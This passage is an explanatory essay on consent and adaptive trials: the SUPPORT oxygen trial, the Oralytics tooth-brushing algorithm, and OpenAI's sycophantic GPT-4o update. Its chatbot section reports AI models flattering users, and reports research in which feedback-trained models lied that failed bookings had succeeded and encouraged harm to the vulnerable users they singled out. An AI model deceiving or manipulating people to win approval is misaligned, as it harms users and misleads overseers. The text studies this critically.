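OHRP adopted the second view in draft guidance that HHS published in 2014. Under the draft, a risk of standard care counts as a risk of the research if at least some participants will get different care than they otherwise would have, and the risks of the two might differ. If measuring that difference is a purpose of the trial, the investigators must generally disclose it. The draft gives the example of a childhood cancer that doctors treat with more or less radiation. More radiation may cause another cancer later, and less may fail to cure the first. Parents asked to let their child's treatment be assigned at random should hear about both risks.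 If researchers only observe what doctors and families choose, the risks of radiation are not risks of the research.

This is the better rule because parents are consenting for one child, and an average over all the children in a hospital doesn't help them decide. The rule need not require pages of warnings, since it covers only risks important enough to justify the trial. Michael Gusmano of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, said in *Standard of Care Draft Guidance Praised, Criticized* that OHRP was on the right track but that ethics boards needed clearer guidance.

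### Was it ordinary care?

SUPPORT differed from the hospital with two doctors because few units seem to have aimed only for the lower half of the range. At one SUPPORT site, doctors normally kept saturation between 88% and 94%. OHRP calculated that a baby who joined the trial there had more than a one-in-four chance of being kept between 85% and 88%, which was unlikely outside the trial.

Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016), in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, looked for evidence of what other hospitals did. In 14 units in the United States, Britain and New Zealand, the upper limit of the target range was always between 92% and 98%, compared with 89% in the trial's lower group. Two surveys, of 120 and 40 American units, also found no upper limit below 92%. Units that accepted saturations as low as 85% had a wider target range, and their staff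 tended to keep babies near the top of it.

Two of the paper's authors worked for Public Citizen, which had campaigned against the trial, and the search covered only publications in English. But the surveys are independent of them and support the same conclusion. The higher target was close to what most babies already received, while the lower target was a real change from it. OHRP had assumed that the trial raised oxygen levels in one group and lowered them in the other by similar amounts. Most of the change in risk probably fell on the babies assigned to the lower target, who had less eye disease but died more often.

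The altered monitors were not ordinary care under any definition. When the display switched between shifted and true values, it could jump by four points for a one-point change in the baby's saturation. The Canadian investigators suspected that this affected how staff adjusted the oxygen. The monitors also had a calibration error that made them read too high, mostly between 87% and 90%, which three of the trials corrected midway. The lower target raised mortality by 38% among babies on corrected monitors. The increase among those on the original monitors was only 6% and could easily be chance.

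### Why the families lost in court

Families of three babies in SUPPORT sued the investigators, the ethics board and the manufacturer of the monitors. Two of the babies had been in the lower-oxygen group and developed neurological problems. The third, in the higher-oxygen group, had retinopathy but no permanent loss of vision. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2015 without a trial because the families could not show that the study, rather than prematurity, had caused the injuries.

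On appeal, the 11th Circuit asked the Alabama Supreme Court in *Lewis v. Moore* (2017) whether study patients who had not been properly warned must also prove that the treatment injured them. Alabama law still had no direct answer when the 11th Circuit returned to the case in *Looney v. Moore* (2018). The judges decided that patients must prove this, and the families lost.

Some of the trial's defenders called the 2015 ruling a vindication. Stephen Latham, a bioethicist at Yale, disagreed in The Hastings Center's *The SUPPORT Study Case*. The judge had made no finding about whether the trial added risk or whether the consent forms were adequate. Latham explains that many courts accept statistical evidence of causation only if it shows that the defendant more than doubled the risk, because only then is it more likely than not that the defendant caused a particular injury.

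SUPPORT's results show how hard that test is to meet. If babies in the lower-target group had died at the higher-target group's rate, about 106 of the 654 would have died instead of 130. Even if the lower target caused all 24 extra deaths, the chance that it caused any particular one of the 130 would be only about one in five, so no family could win. Severe eye disease was just over twice as common with the higher target, but a court would compare that rate with the rate under care outside the trial, which mostly aimed high as well. Lawsuits therefore give researchers little reason to disclose moderate risks, and enforcement depends on ethics boards and regulators.

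OHRP did not enforce its finding either. In June 2013 it suspended action against the university and promised to take no action over similar trials until it had issued guidance. In May 2025 it closed the case with a letter, published by HHS, in which it expressed regret for the delay and cited only its draft guidance from 2014.

### Learning from every patient

Hospitals could lower the oxygen target for every baby on a ward without asking any parent, and some were doing so, but they needed consent if they wanted to study whether the change was safe. This is a strong argument for revising the rules, and a group of ethicists and doctors had proposed a replacement two months before OHRP's first letter.

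In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) reject the sharp line American rules draw between research and treatment. They want hospitals to learn continuously from the care they give, because many patients die of medical errors and adults receive only about half of the treatments recommended for them. They report that worries about research oversight almost halted the expansion of a programme that had saved thousands of lives by preventing infections from intravenous lines.

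Their framework has seven duties. Six fall on doctors, researchers, managers and those who pay for care, who must respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient the best available care, avoid imposing non-medical burdens, reduce unjust inequalities in health, and keep learning from practice. The seventh falls on patients, who should contribute to this learning. None of the duties automatically outranks the others.

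Consent would then depend on what a study changes for the patient. Faden and colleagues argue that few patients have deep personal values about how often a laboratory repeats a routine test, so a hospital could compare two schedules without asking each patient for consent. Other studies would still need express consent. Applied Clinical Trials quotes three of the framework's authors saying the present system "grew out of a scandal-ridden period", when researchers exposed people to serious risks without their knowledge.

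The main objection, from OHRP's June letter, is that doctors must do what they think best for each patient, while researchers may assign treatments at random, and in return society asks researchers to tell people how taking part could change their risks. A duty to take part also seems unfair to patients who may never benefit, for example because they can't afford the improved care. Faden and colleagues partly answer this second objection by making fairness one of the duties.

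A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to decide which comparisons are low-risk. Eleven of the 22 SUPPORT consent forms stated that there was no predictable increase in risk, but mortality then differed by almost four percentage points. The framework would probably have required consent for SUPPORT, because death and blindness matter to every parent. Researchers following it would also compare each patient's expected benefit with what the patient would have received otherwise, a comparison the consent forms left out. Ten years later, in *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems*, Califf, Faden and colleagues (2023) were still discussing how to put the idea into practice.

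### Current rules for trials and records

American rules let an ethics board waive or simplify consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine check-up. It must also be impractical to do the study without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. These rules have long applied to federally funded research, and in January 2024 the Food and Drug Administration extended them to the drug and device trials it regulates.

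The difficulty is again how to measure risk. The ethics board for the trial comparing early with late vasopressin waived individual consent, although the investigators were looking for a difference in deaths. Under OHRP's draft guidance, that possible difference would be a foreseeable risk of the research. The vasopressin trial had a safeguard that SUPPORT lacked, because doctors could see the true measurements and depart from the assigned strategy.

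European Union law allows simplified consent in a narrower set of trials. These trials must assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to licensed medicines used in the approved way, and must take place in a single country. Patients receive information beforehand and can refuse. Britain's amended regulations on trials of medicines, in force since April 2026, also allow simpler consent in some low-risk trials.

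Rules for research on existing records are looser because this research does not change anyone's treatment. They deal mainly with privacy. In the United States, researchers can generally use existing records without consent if they cannot identify the patients, which is how so many teams could study the Boston intensive-care data. In England and Wales, researchers who need identifiable records without consent must get special approval, which is given on the advice of an independent committee. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in October 2024, calls for consent to the storage and foreseeable reuse of identifiable data. Where getting consent is impossible or impracticable, an ethics committee must approve the study. A European Union regulation that took effect in March 2025 will let researchers apply for access to health records across the union, mostly from 2029,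 and will give patients the right to opt out.

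## An algorithm that learned during a trial: prompts for tooth-brushing and walking

Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, learned from its participants during their trial, whereas the AI Clinician and the insulin systems learned before any patient received their advice. Twice a day, its reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt about brushing their teeth, and once a week it updated its policy based on how everyone had brushed. Exploration meant only that some participants got a prompt they didn't need and others missed one that might have helped.

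### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

Oralytics used a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant again at every decision, often more than a hundred times, whereas a SMART usually randomises people twice. Susan Murphy helped develop both designs. An early micro-randomised trial tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk.

In that trial, 44 adults wore activity trackers for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion, either to take a walk or to break up a period of sitting. The investigators counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Predrag Klasnja, Murphy and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). At the start of the study, the increase was 66%, or 167 steps, but it faded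 over the following weeks. Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24%.

Thirty-five steps is a tiny benefit. The fading of the effect matters more for anyone designing a policy, because an app that always sends a suggestion will seem to work well in its first week and poorly by its sixth. An ordinary trial, which gives half the participants the app and the rest nothing, would not have shown which suggestions worked or when they stopped working. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes the successor trial, HeartSteps II, which follows people for a year.

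A micro-randomised trial needs so few people because its main analysis estimates only the effect of one prompt on the next outcome, while everything else continues as it did in the trial. Each observation therefore needs a weight for only one decision. Comparing two complete policies over 140 decisions would mean multiplying 140 weights together, and almost nobody's record would match, as happened in sepsis.

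### What Oralytics tried to maximise

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 adults from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant got an electric toothbrush with sensors and stayed in the trial for 70 days, which gave 140 decisions per person. The algorithm took account of the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received, and whether they had opened the app the day before.

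The team scored each brushing session as the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm's reward was

*R* = *Q* − *C*

where *Q* is this score and *C* is a penalty for over-prompting. The penalty is zero if the app sends nothing. A prompt costs a fixed amount if the person has lately been brushing well and receiving many prompts. It costs a further amount if recent prompts exceed a second threshold, however well the person brushes.

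The penalty accounts for delayed harm, since a prompt today may make someone ignore tomorrow's. A full reinforcement learning model would estimate such delayed effects from the data, but the designers judged that 140 noisy decisions per person were too few. They chose a contextual bandit, a simpler algorithm that considers only the immediate reward in the current situation, and added the penalty to the reward by hand. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes tuning the penalty on simulated users.

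### Thompson sampling

The algorithm used a version of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a prompt. This method chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the better one. Suppose an app has tried each option ten times in the same situation, and people brushed for a full two minutes six times with a prompt and four times without. The algorithm first works out how well each possible success rate fits these results. The best-fitting rates are 60% with a prompt and 40% without, but many other rates are plausible after so few tries.

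The algorithm then draws one plausible rate at random for each option and chooses the option with the higher rate. If it draws 52% with a prompt and 45% without, it sends a prompt. It then uses data on how the person brushed to update the range of plausible rates for prompting before the next decision.

If every rate was equally plausible at the start, there is an 80% chance that the draw for prompting will be higher and the app will send a prompt. With the same success rates after 40 tries of each option, the chance would be 96%, and after 100 tries of each, 99.8%. The algorithm explores a lot while it has little data and almost stops once the data clearly favour one option.

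Oralytics replaced the two success rates with a regression that predicts the reward in any situation, fitted to all participants' data together. The predicted benefit of a prompt is *f*(*s*)ᵀβ, where *f*(*s*) describes the situation and β is a set of weights the algorithm has to learn. The chance of sending a prompt is

π = E[ρ(*f*(*s*)ᵀβ)]

averaged over all plausible values of β. In plain Thompson sampling, ρ is 1 if the benefit is positive and 0 if it is not. Oralytics used a smooth S-shaped curve instead, running from 0.2 to 0.8.

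### Never below 20% or above 80%

These limits guarantee overlap, meaning that in every situation each participant had at least a 20% chance of getting a prompt and at least a 20% chance of not getting one. An analyst who weights each observation by one over its probability therefore never needs a weight above 5. If the chance of a prompt were 99.8%, an occasion without one would need a weight of 500.

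The weights are necessary because a learning algorithm, like a doctor, treats some people more than others. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) analysed 69 of the participants and divided each day into two halves. People brushed in 54.5% of the half-days with a prompt and about 57% of those without one. The slight apparent harm from prompts may well be confounding by indication, because the penalty discouraged prompts to people who were already brushing well. Unlike hospital records, the software's records include the exact probability behind every choice, so analysts can correct for this confounding without guessing.

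The limits also restrict the effect of a faulty algorithm. Over the 70 days, participants would have received 112 prompts on average if a bug had pushed every probability to the top of its range, and 28 if it had pushed every probability to the bottom. They actually received about 48. The drawback is that the app withholds a prompt one time in five even when the evidence strongly favours sending it.

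### Practising on people who never got a prompt

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tested candidate algorithms on simulated participants before the launch. They built the simulator from the brushing records of 31 people in an earlier 90-day study. None of those people had received prompts, so the team had to assume how much a prompt would help. Such a simulator can show which algorithm performs best if the assumptions are right, but not whether prompts work.

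The algorithm's starting estimates came from a pilot with nine people over 35 days. In the main trial, the algorithm used only those estimates to choose prompts until the first weekly update after the fifteenth participant had started.

The simulator helped the team decide whether to learn a single policy for everyone or a separate one for each person, and the shared policy did better. After the trial, the team repeated the comparison in a new simulator built from the trial's own data. The shared policy did better again, with an average score of 69.7 seconds against 69.4. The team concluded that sharing had been worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds has no practical effect on dental health.

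### Did it learn anything?

The team left the trial's main question, whether a prompt improves the next brushing session, for a separate analysis. In 2024 they published results on whether the algorithm had learned. They re-ran it 500 times on simulated participants for whom prompts made no difference in a given situation, and compared its estimates with those from the real trial. If the real estimates looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

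They tried this for 16 situations, using data from 72 participants, and highlighted three. The algorithm seems to have learned that prompts help in the evening for people who have been brushing badly, have received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It also learned that prompts do not help in the morning for people who brush well, have received more prompts and use the app. The third situation was the morning for people who brush badly. There the estimates rose steadily during the trial, which looked like learning, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

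This is moderate evidence. With 16 situations, one or two may stand out by luck. The estimates also describe the reward, which includes the penalty for sending prompts, so prompts to good brushers may look useless partly because of that penalty.

Many prompts also came too late. Gullapalli and colleagues found 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, and in 47.6% of them the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. The app relied on the usual brushing times participants gave at enrollment and never updated them. Trella and colleagues report that prompts were scheduled an hour before the stated time, but Gullapalli and colleagues report that they were scheduled at the stated time. Either way, late prompts dilute any effect of the timely ones.

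The follow-up trial addresses the timing of the prompts. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, a copy of its registry entry, gives the main outcome as the change over 19 weeks in how well participants keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing. The entry describes an algorithm that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts, but according to Gullapalli and colleagues the chance of a prompt is now fixed at 50% and only the timing adapts. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of brushing sessions came within three hours after the time the algorithm picked, compared with 49% for the times people had reported themselves. The algorithm's times were therefore closer to when these people brushed, but this is not yet evidence that they brushed better.

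### Why ordinary statistics fail

Data from a learning algorithm can mislead even when every choice was random. Suppose a prompt works half the time. An app sends it once, and sends it again only if it worked. Half the time the first prompt fails, and the recorded success rate is 0%. Otherwise the recorded rate is 100% or 50%, equally often. The average is 37.5% instead of 50%, because the app stops collecting data when the first prompt fails. If the app still sent a second prompt 20% of the time after a failure, an analyst could give those second results five times the weight, and the estimate would be right on average.

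Sharing data between participants also makes their records dependent on one another. If the first few people happen to respond well, everyone who joins later gets more prompts. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) proved that the standard formula can then underestimate the uncertainty, which makes confidence intervals too narrow. Its corrected formula, the adaptive sandwich estimator, accounts for chance variation in the policy itself and works even if the algorithm's model of behaviour is wrong.

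It does require the policy to settle down as the number of participants grows, which the smooth curve helps it do. Under plain Thompson sampling, if prompts make no difference, the probability of sending one can end up at almost any value, and a repeat of the trial could give a quite different policy. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) warns that LinUCB, another popular algorithm, may also fail to settle when its model is wrong. In simulations from the paper's 2026 version, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time for algorithms with smooth, limited probabilities.

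Analysts can also simulate the whole experiment many times, including the learning algorithm, to see how much the results vary. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) obtained intervals up to 50% narrower this way, with the largest reductions for options the algorithm had rarely chosen.

### What went wrong

Federally funded trials in the United States must register their treatments in advance, and if engineers change an algorithm by hand during a trial, nobody can say exactly what the trial tested. The Oralytics team therefore settled the learning rule and the software's responses to failures before the trial began. Every morning the software prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so that a phone that lost contact could still follow it. The table lists the failures that affected the algorithm.

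| Failure | Fallback | Days | People affected each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server down | Follow the last schedule on the phone | 4 | 23 or 24 |
| Database unreadable | Send each prompt with a 50% chance | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| App data missing | Leave the affected data out of the learning | 8 | 1 |

Altogether, fallbacks covered about 2% of the days that participants spent in the trial.

In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sort such problems by severity. Red problems harm participants' experience or ruin data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones only need recording for later analysis. The software emailed engineers when it detected a problem, and staff checked a dashboard every day. The staff never found the algorithm sending too many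 or too few prompts.

The grades are too lenient. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had not waited long enough for the algorithm's reply and had sent out blank schedules. The team graded this green because the algorithm was working, but the participants went without prompts. An engineering fault also ruined the data of seven of the 79 participants. A monitoring system for a riskier treatment should grade each failure by its effect on the patient, regardless of which component failed.

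MiWaves, a similar trial of prompts to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, had a more worrying incident. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them, and it assigned one person's treatment to another. Engineers fixed the mismatch within a day. The mix-up was harmless because the treatments were only prompts, but a similar error with insulin doses could be fatal.

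### Could a learner like this choose drugs?

Oralytics could explore freely because a wrong choice did almost no harm. In the invented hospital described at the start, an algorithm that had to leave 20% of severe patients untreated would cause 40 extra deaths per 1,000 severe patients, no matter how much it had learned. Tossing a coin when the database fails would be just as unacceptable there.

Feedback was also quick, with each brushing score usually available to the algorithm by the next day, and a missed prompt in the morning hardly affected the evening. In sepsis, it may take weeks to know whether a patient survives, so a weekly update would have little outcome data to use. The Oralytics participants were adults who had agreed to take part and could ignore the messages or delete the app.

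The limits can still be useful for drugs if they apply only to choices that doctors consider open. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a treatment such as a drug can have side effects, the patient's current condition should restrict the options. An algorithm might then randomise between two accepted times for starting vasopressin, but leave doctors to treat a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. The safety would come from the people who listed the options, since the algorithm could only learn which option was better.

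### Devices that change after approval

Regulators have traditionally approved a fixed device and required a new review for important changes, which does not suit software that keeps learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now accepts predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device and, if the FDA authorises both, can make the listed changes without applying again. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

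The plan may include changes that software makes automatically, but the FDA expects them to be few, specific and testable. This suits a company that retrains a model on new scans and releases it only if its accuracy passes a set threshold. It is harder to apply to Oralytics, which updated its policy on Sunday mornings and used the new version immediately. A manufacturer would have to write automatic tests that could reject a bad update, and say in advance how much the policy could change. An app that only encourages brushing would probably avoid these rules, because the FDA largely leaves low-risk wellness products alone.

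The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. The provider does not need a new assessment for changes it specified at the first one. It must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

Neither scheme gives a manufacturer general permission to experiment on patients. A plan can authorise an update that makes a device more accurate. But withholding a treatment from one patient in five to find out whether it works would normally be research, which needs an ethics committee's approval and, in most cases, the patients' consent.

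## A chatbot trained on its users' reactions

A company can change how a chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people without asking an ethics committee or the users. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, about 100,000 times as many as joined the START trial of HIV drugs.

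### How ratings entered the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its updates. Engineers take a model trained on large amounts of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the engineers score them on several signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the terms used for treatment policies, the history was the conversation so far, the treatment was the next answer, and the reward depended partly on what the user thought of that answer.

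The weight given to each signal can determine what the model learns. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.66, if approval makes up 20% of the reward, but the flattering one scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, if approval makes up half. OpenAI has not published its weights, but its early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

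### Good test results and a bad feeling

OpenAI tested the update in three ways before releasing it. The first was offline testing, which scores a model's answers to prepared prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The second was an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The users who got the update liked it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

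In the third test, experienced staff talked with the model, and some said it felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

An A/B test is a kind of randomised trial, and this one probably measured users' preferences correctly, since they did prefer the new version. Its fault was that it measured only preference. A sleeping pill trial would have the same fault if it recorded only whether patients wanted more pills.

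The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

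The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less obviously than the one it replaced, and it stayed in place for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and give more weight to its expert testers. Problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. The company also promised to announce small changes, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a minor change to a model's personality in January 2026. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still judges its own launches and still wants people to come back. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a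 memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end.

### Approval in place of welfare

A user's approval is a surrogate outcome, like time in range in the insulin trials, but a less reliable one. Nobody has shown that a thumbs-up today predicts whether a person will be better off next month. It may sometimes predict that they will be worse off, because a person with a delusion may welcome an answer that confirms it.

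The chatbot can also change the person who gives the rating. Flattery can make people trust a chatbot more and rate its later answers more highly, even if the advice is no better. A blood-pressure drug, by contrast, has no effect on the cuff that measures the pressure.

Training a chatbot on approval can also reward it for treating vulnerable people differently. Suppose 1,000 people ask it whether they can stop taking a drug they need. Of these, 980 give a thumbs-up to a warning 70% of the time and to encouragement to stop 20% of the time. The other 20 badly want to stop, and they give a thumbs-up to a warning 30% of the time and to encouragement 90% of the time.

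| Policy | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Encourage everyone | 196 | 18 | 214 |
| Encourage only the 20 | 686 | 18 | 704 |

The third policy gets the most approval. It adapts to each person's history, as a good treatment policy should, but the aim is to please them. An A/B test would show approval rising from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a small improvement.

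### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training can find such a policy. Williams and colleagues started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Training then made answers that got a thumbs-up more likely and answers that got a thumbs-down less likely. Williams and colleagues collected ratings of the new model's answers and repeated the process.

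Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book trips for users, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted it to. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

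The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, with little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data, which stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after the harmful training, including when 2% of users were vulnerable.

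The experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward bad answers, but not how many real people would, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The GPT-4o update matches part of the result, since user ratings pushed the model towards flattery and the offline tests missed it. OpenAI has not reported that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users, so the evidence for that finding still comes only from simulation.

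### What happened to real people

Flattery is common in chatbots, and people like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

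Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. The final version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

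This is good evidence that an answer can win more approval while leaving the user worse off, and that it can change the person who rates it. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because participants reported their intentions immediately after a conversation. It also does not show that training on ratings made the 11 models flattering, since they could have learned to flatter from text.

Evidence on serious harm is harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some users instead say the chatbot helped them, including a man quoted in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis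 or mania in their conversations. None of these figures has a comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This could be confounding by indication, since lonely or distressed people may spend more time with a chatbot. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later.

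OpenAI's A/B tests had comparison groups, so they could have shown whether one version led to more crises than another. But in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

University researchers who experiment on people online face more formal oversight, but it can also fail. In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView revealed that a University of Zurich team had been testing AI persuasion there. Members post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months without disclosing that AI had written them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual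 assault, among others.

For some comments, the team first used another model to infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. These personalised comments did best, changing minds 18% of the time. According to iAfrica, a draft of the results put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That comparison is weak because the team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but not to AI or human replies.

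The researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the Reddit users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, as a spokesperson explained in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators complained, the committee issued a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

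OpenAI had also used r/ChangeMyView to measure how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy. The moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI did not experiment on people without their consent. The Zurich team could have learned much of what it wanted to know the same way, or by recruiting volunteers.

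### May a firm test without asking?

OpenAI could run its A/B test without submitting a plan to a committee, as the Zurich team had to. The American consent rules that governed SUPPORT do not usually cover a company's test of its own chatbot. Unlike the people in the Reddit threads, ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to a machine, but they did not know they were trying out a new personality. They also far outnumbered the Reddit users.

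Firms have a serious argument for routine testing. They have to change their products, and if they don't test a change on a few people first, everyone gets it untested. Testing a bad update on 1% of 500 million users affects 5 million people instead of all of them. Asking for consent to every change of wording would annoy people, and most would agree without reading. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) argues that chatbot engineers can experiment more freely than doctors because less is usually at stake, unless the conversation involves major life advice.

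OpenAI admitted after the update that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Testing an update on a small group first protects other users only if the test can detect harm. The April test measured approval and use, so it could not protect the other 99% of users, and OpenAI released the update to them because the result was good.

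A reasonable rule would let firms test layouts and minor wording under a general notice. If a new version might affect people's mental health or medical decisions, firms should first test it on adults who know the risk and have agreed to take part. OpenAI's proposed early trials with volunteers could serve this purpose. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, condemns the Zurich study but defends open experiments by independent researchers. Such experiments are needed here because a firm has little reason to look for harm from a feature that brings people back.

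### Eight states go to court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. The states want fines and court orders requiring changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

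OpenAI replied that it has built in protections such as parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants industry-wide rules. No court has ruled on the claims. The states are relying mainly on consumer-protection law, which concerns what a company told its customers, so they may not need to prove individual injuries, which the SUPPORT families could not do.

### What a medical chatbot learns from

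A chatbot that gives medical advice has usually learned from text and from people's opinions of its answers. Weisenthal describes the training as a search for the policy π that maximises

E[*S*(*A*, *Q*)] − λ × *d*(π, π₀)

where *Q* is the question, *A* is the answer and *S* is the user's satisfaction with it. The second term keeps the policy close to π₀, a model that imitates human writing, and λ sets how strongly. The insulin system RL-DITR had a similar penalty for departing from doctors' doses, but its reward came from patients' glucose. A treatment policy should maximise the patient's own outcome, and nothing in this formula measures that.

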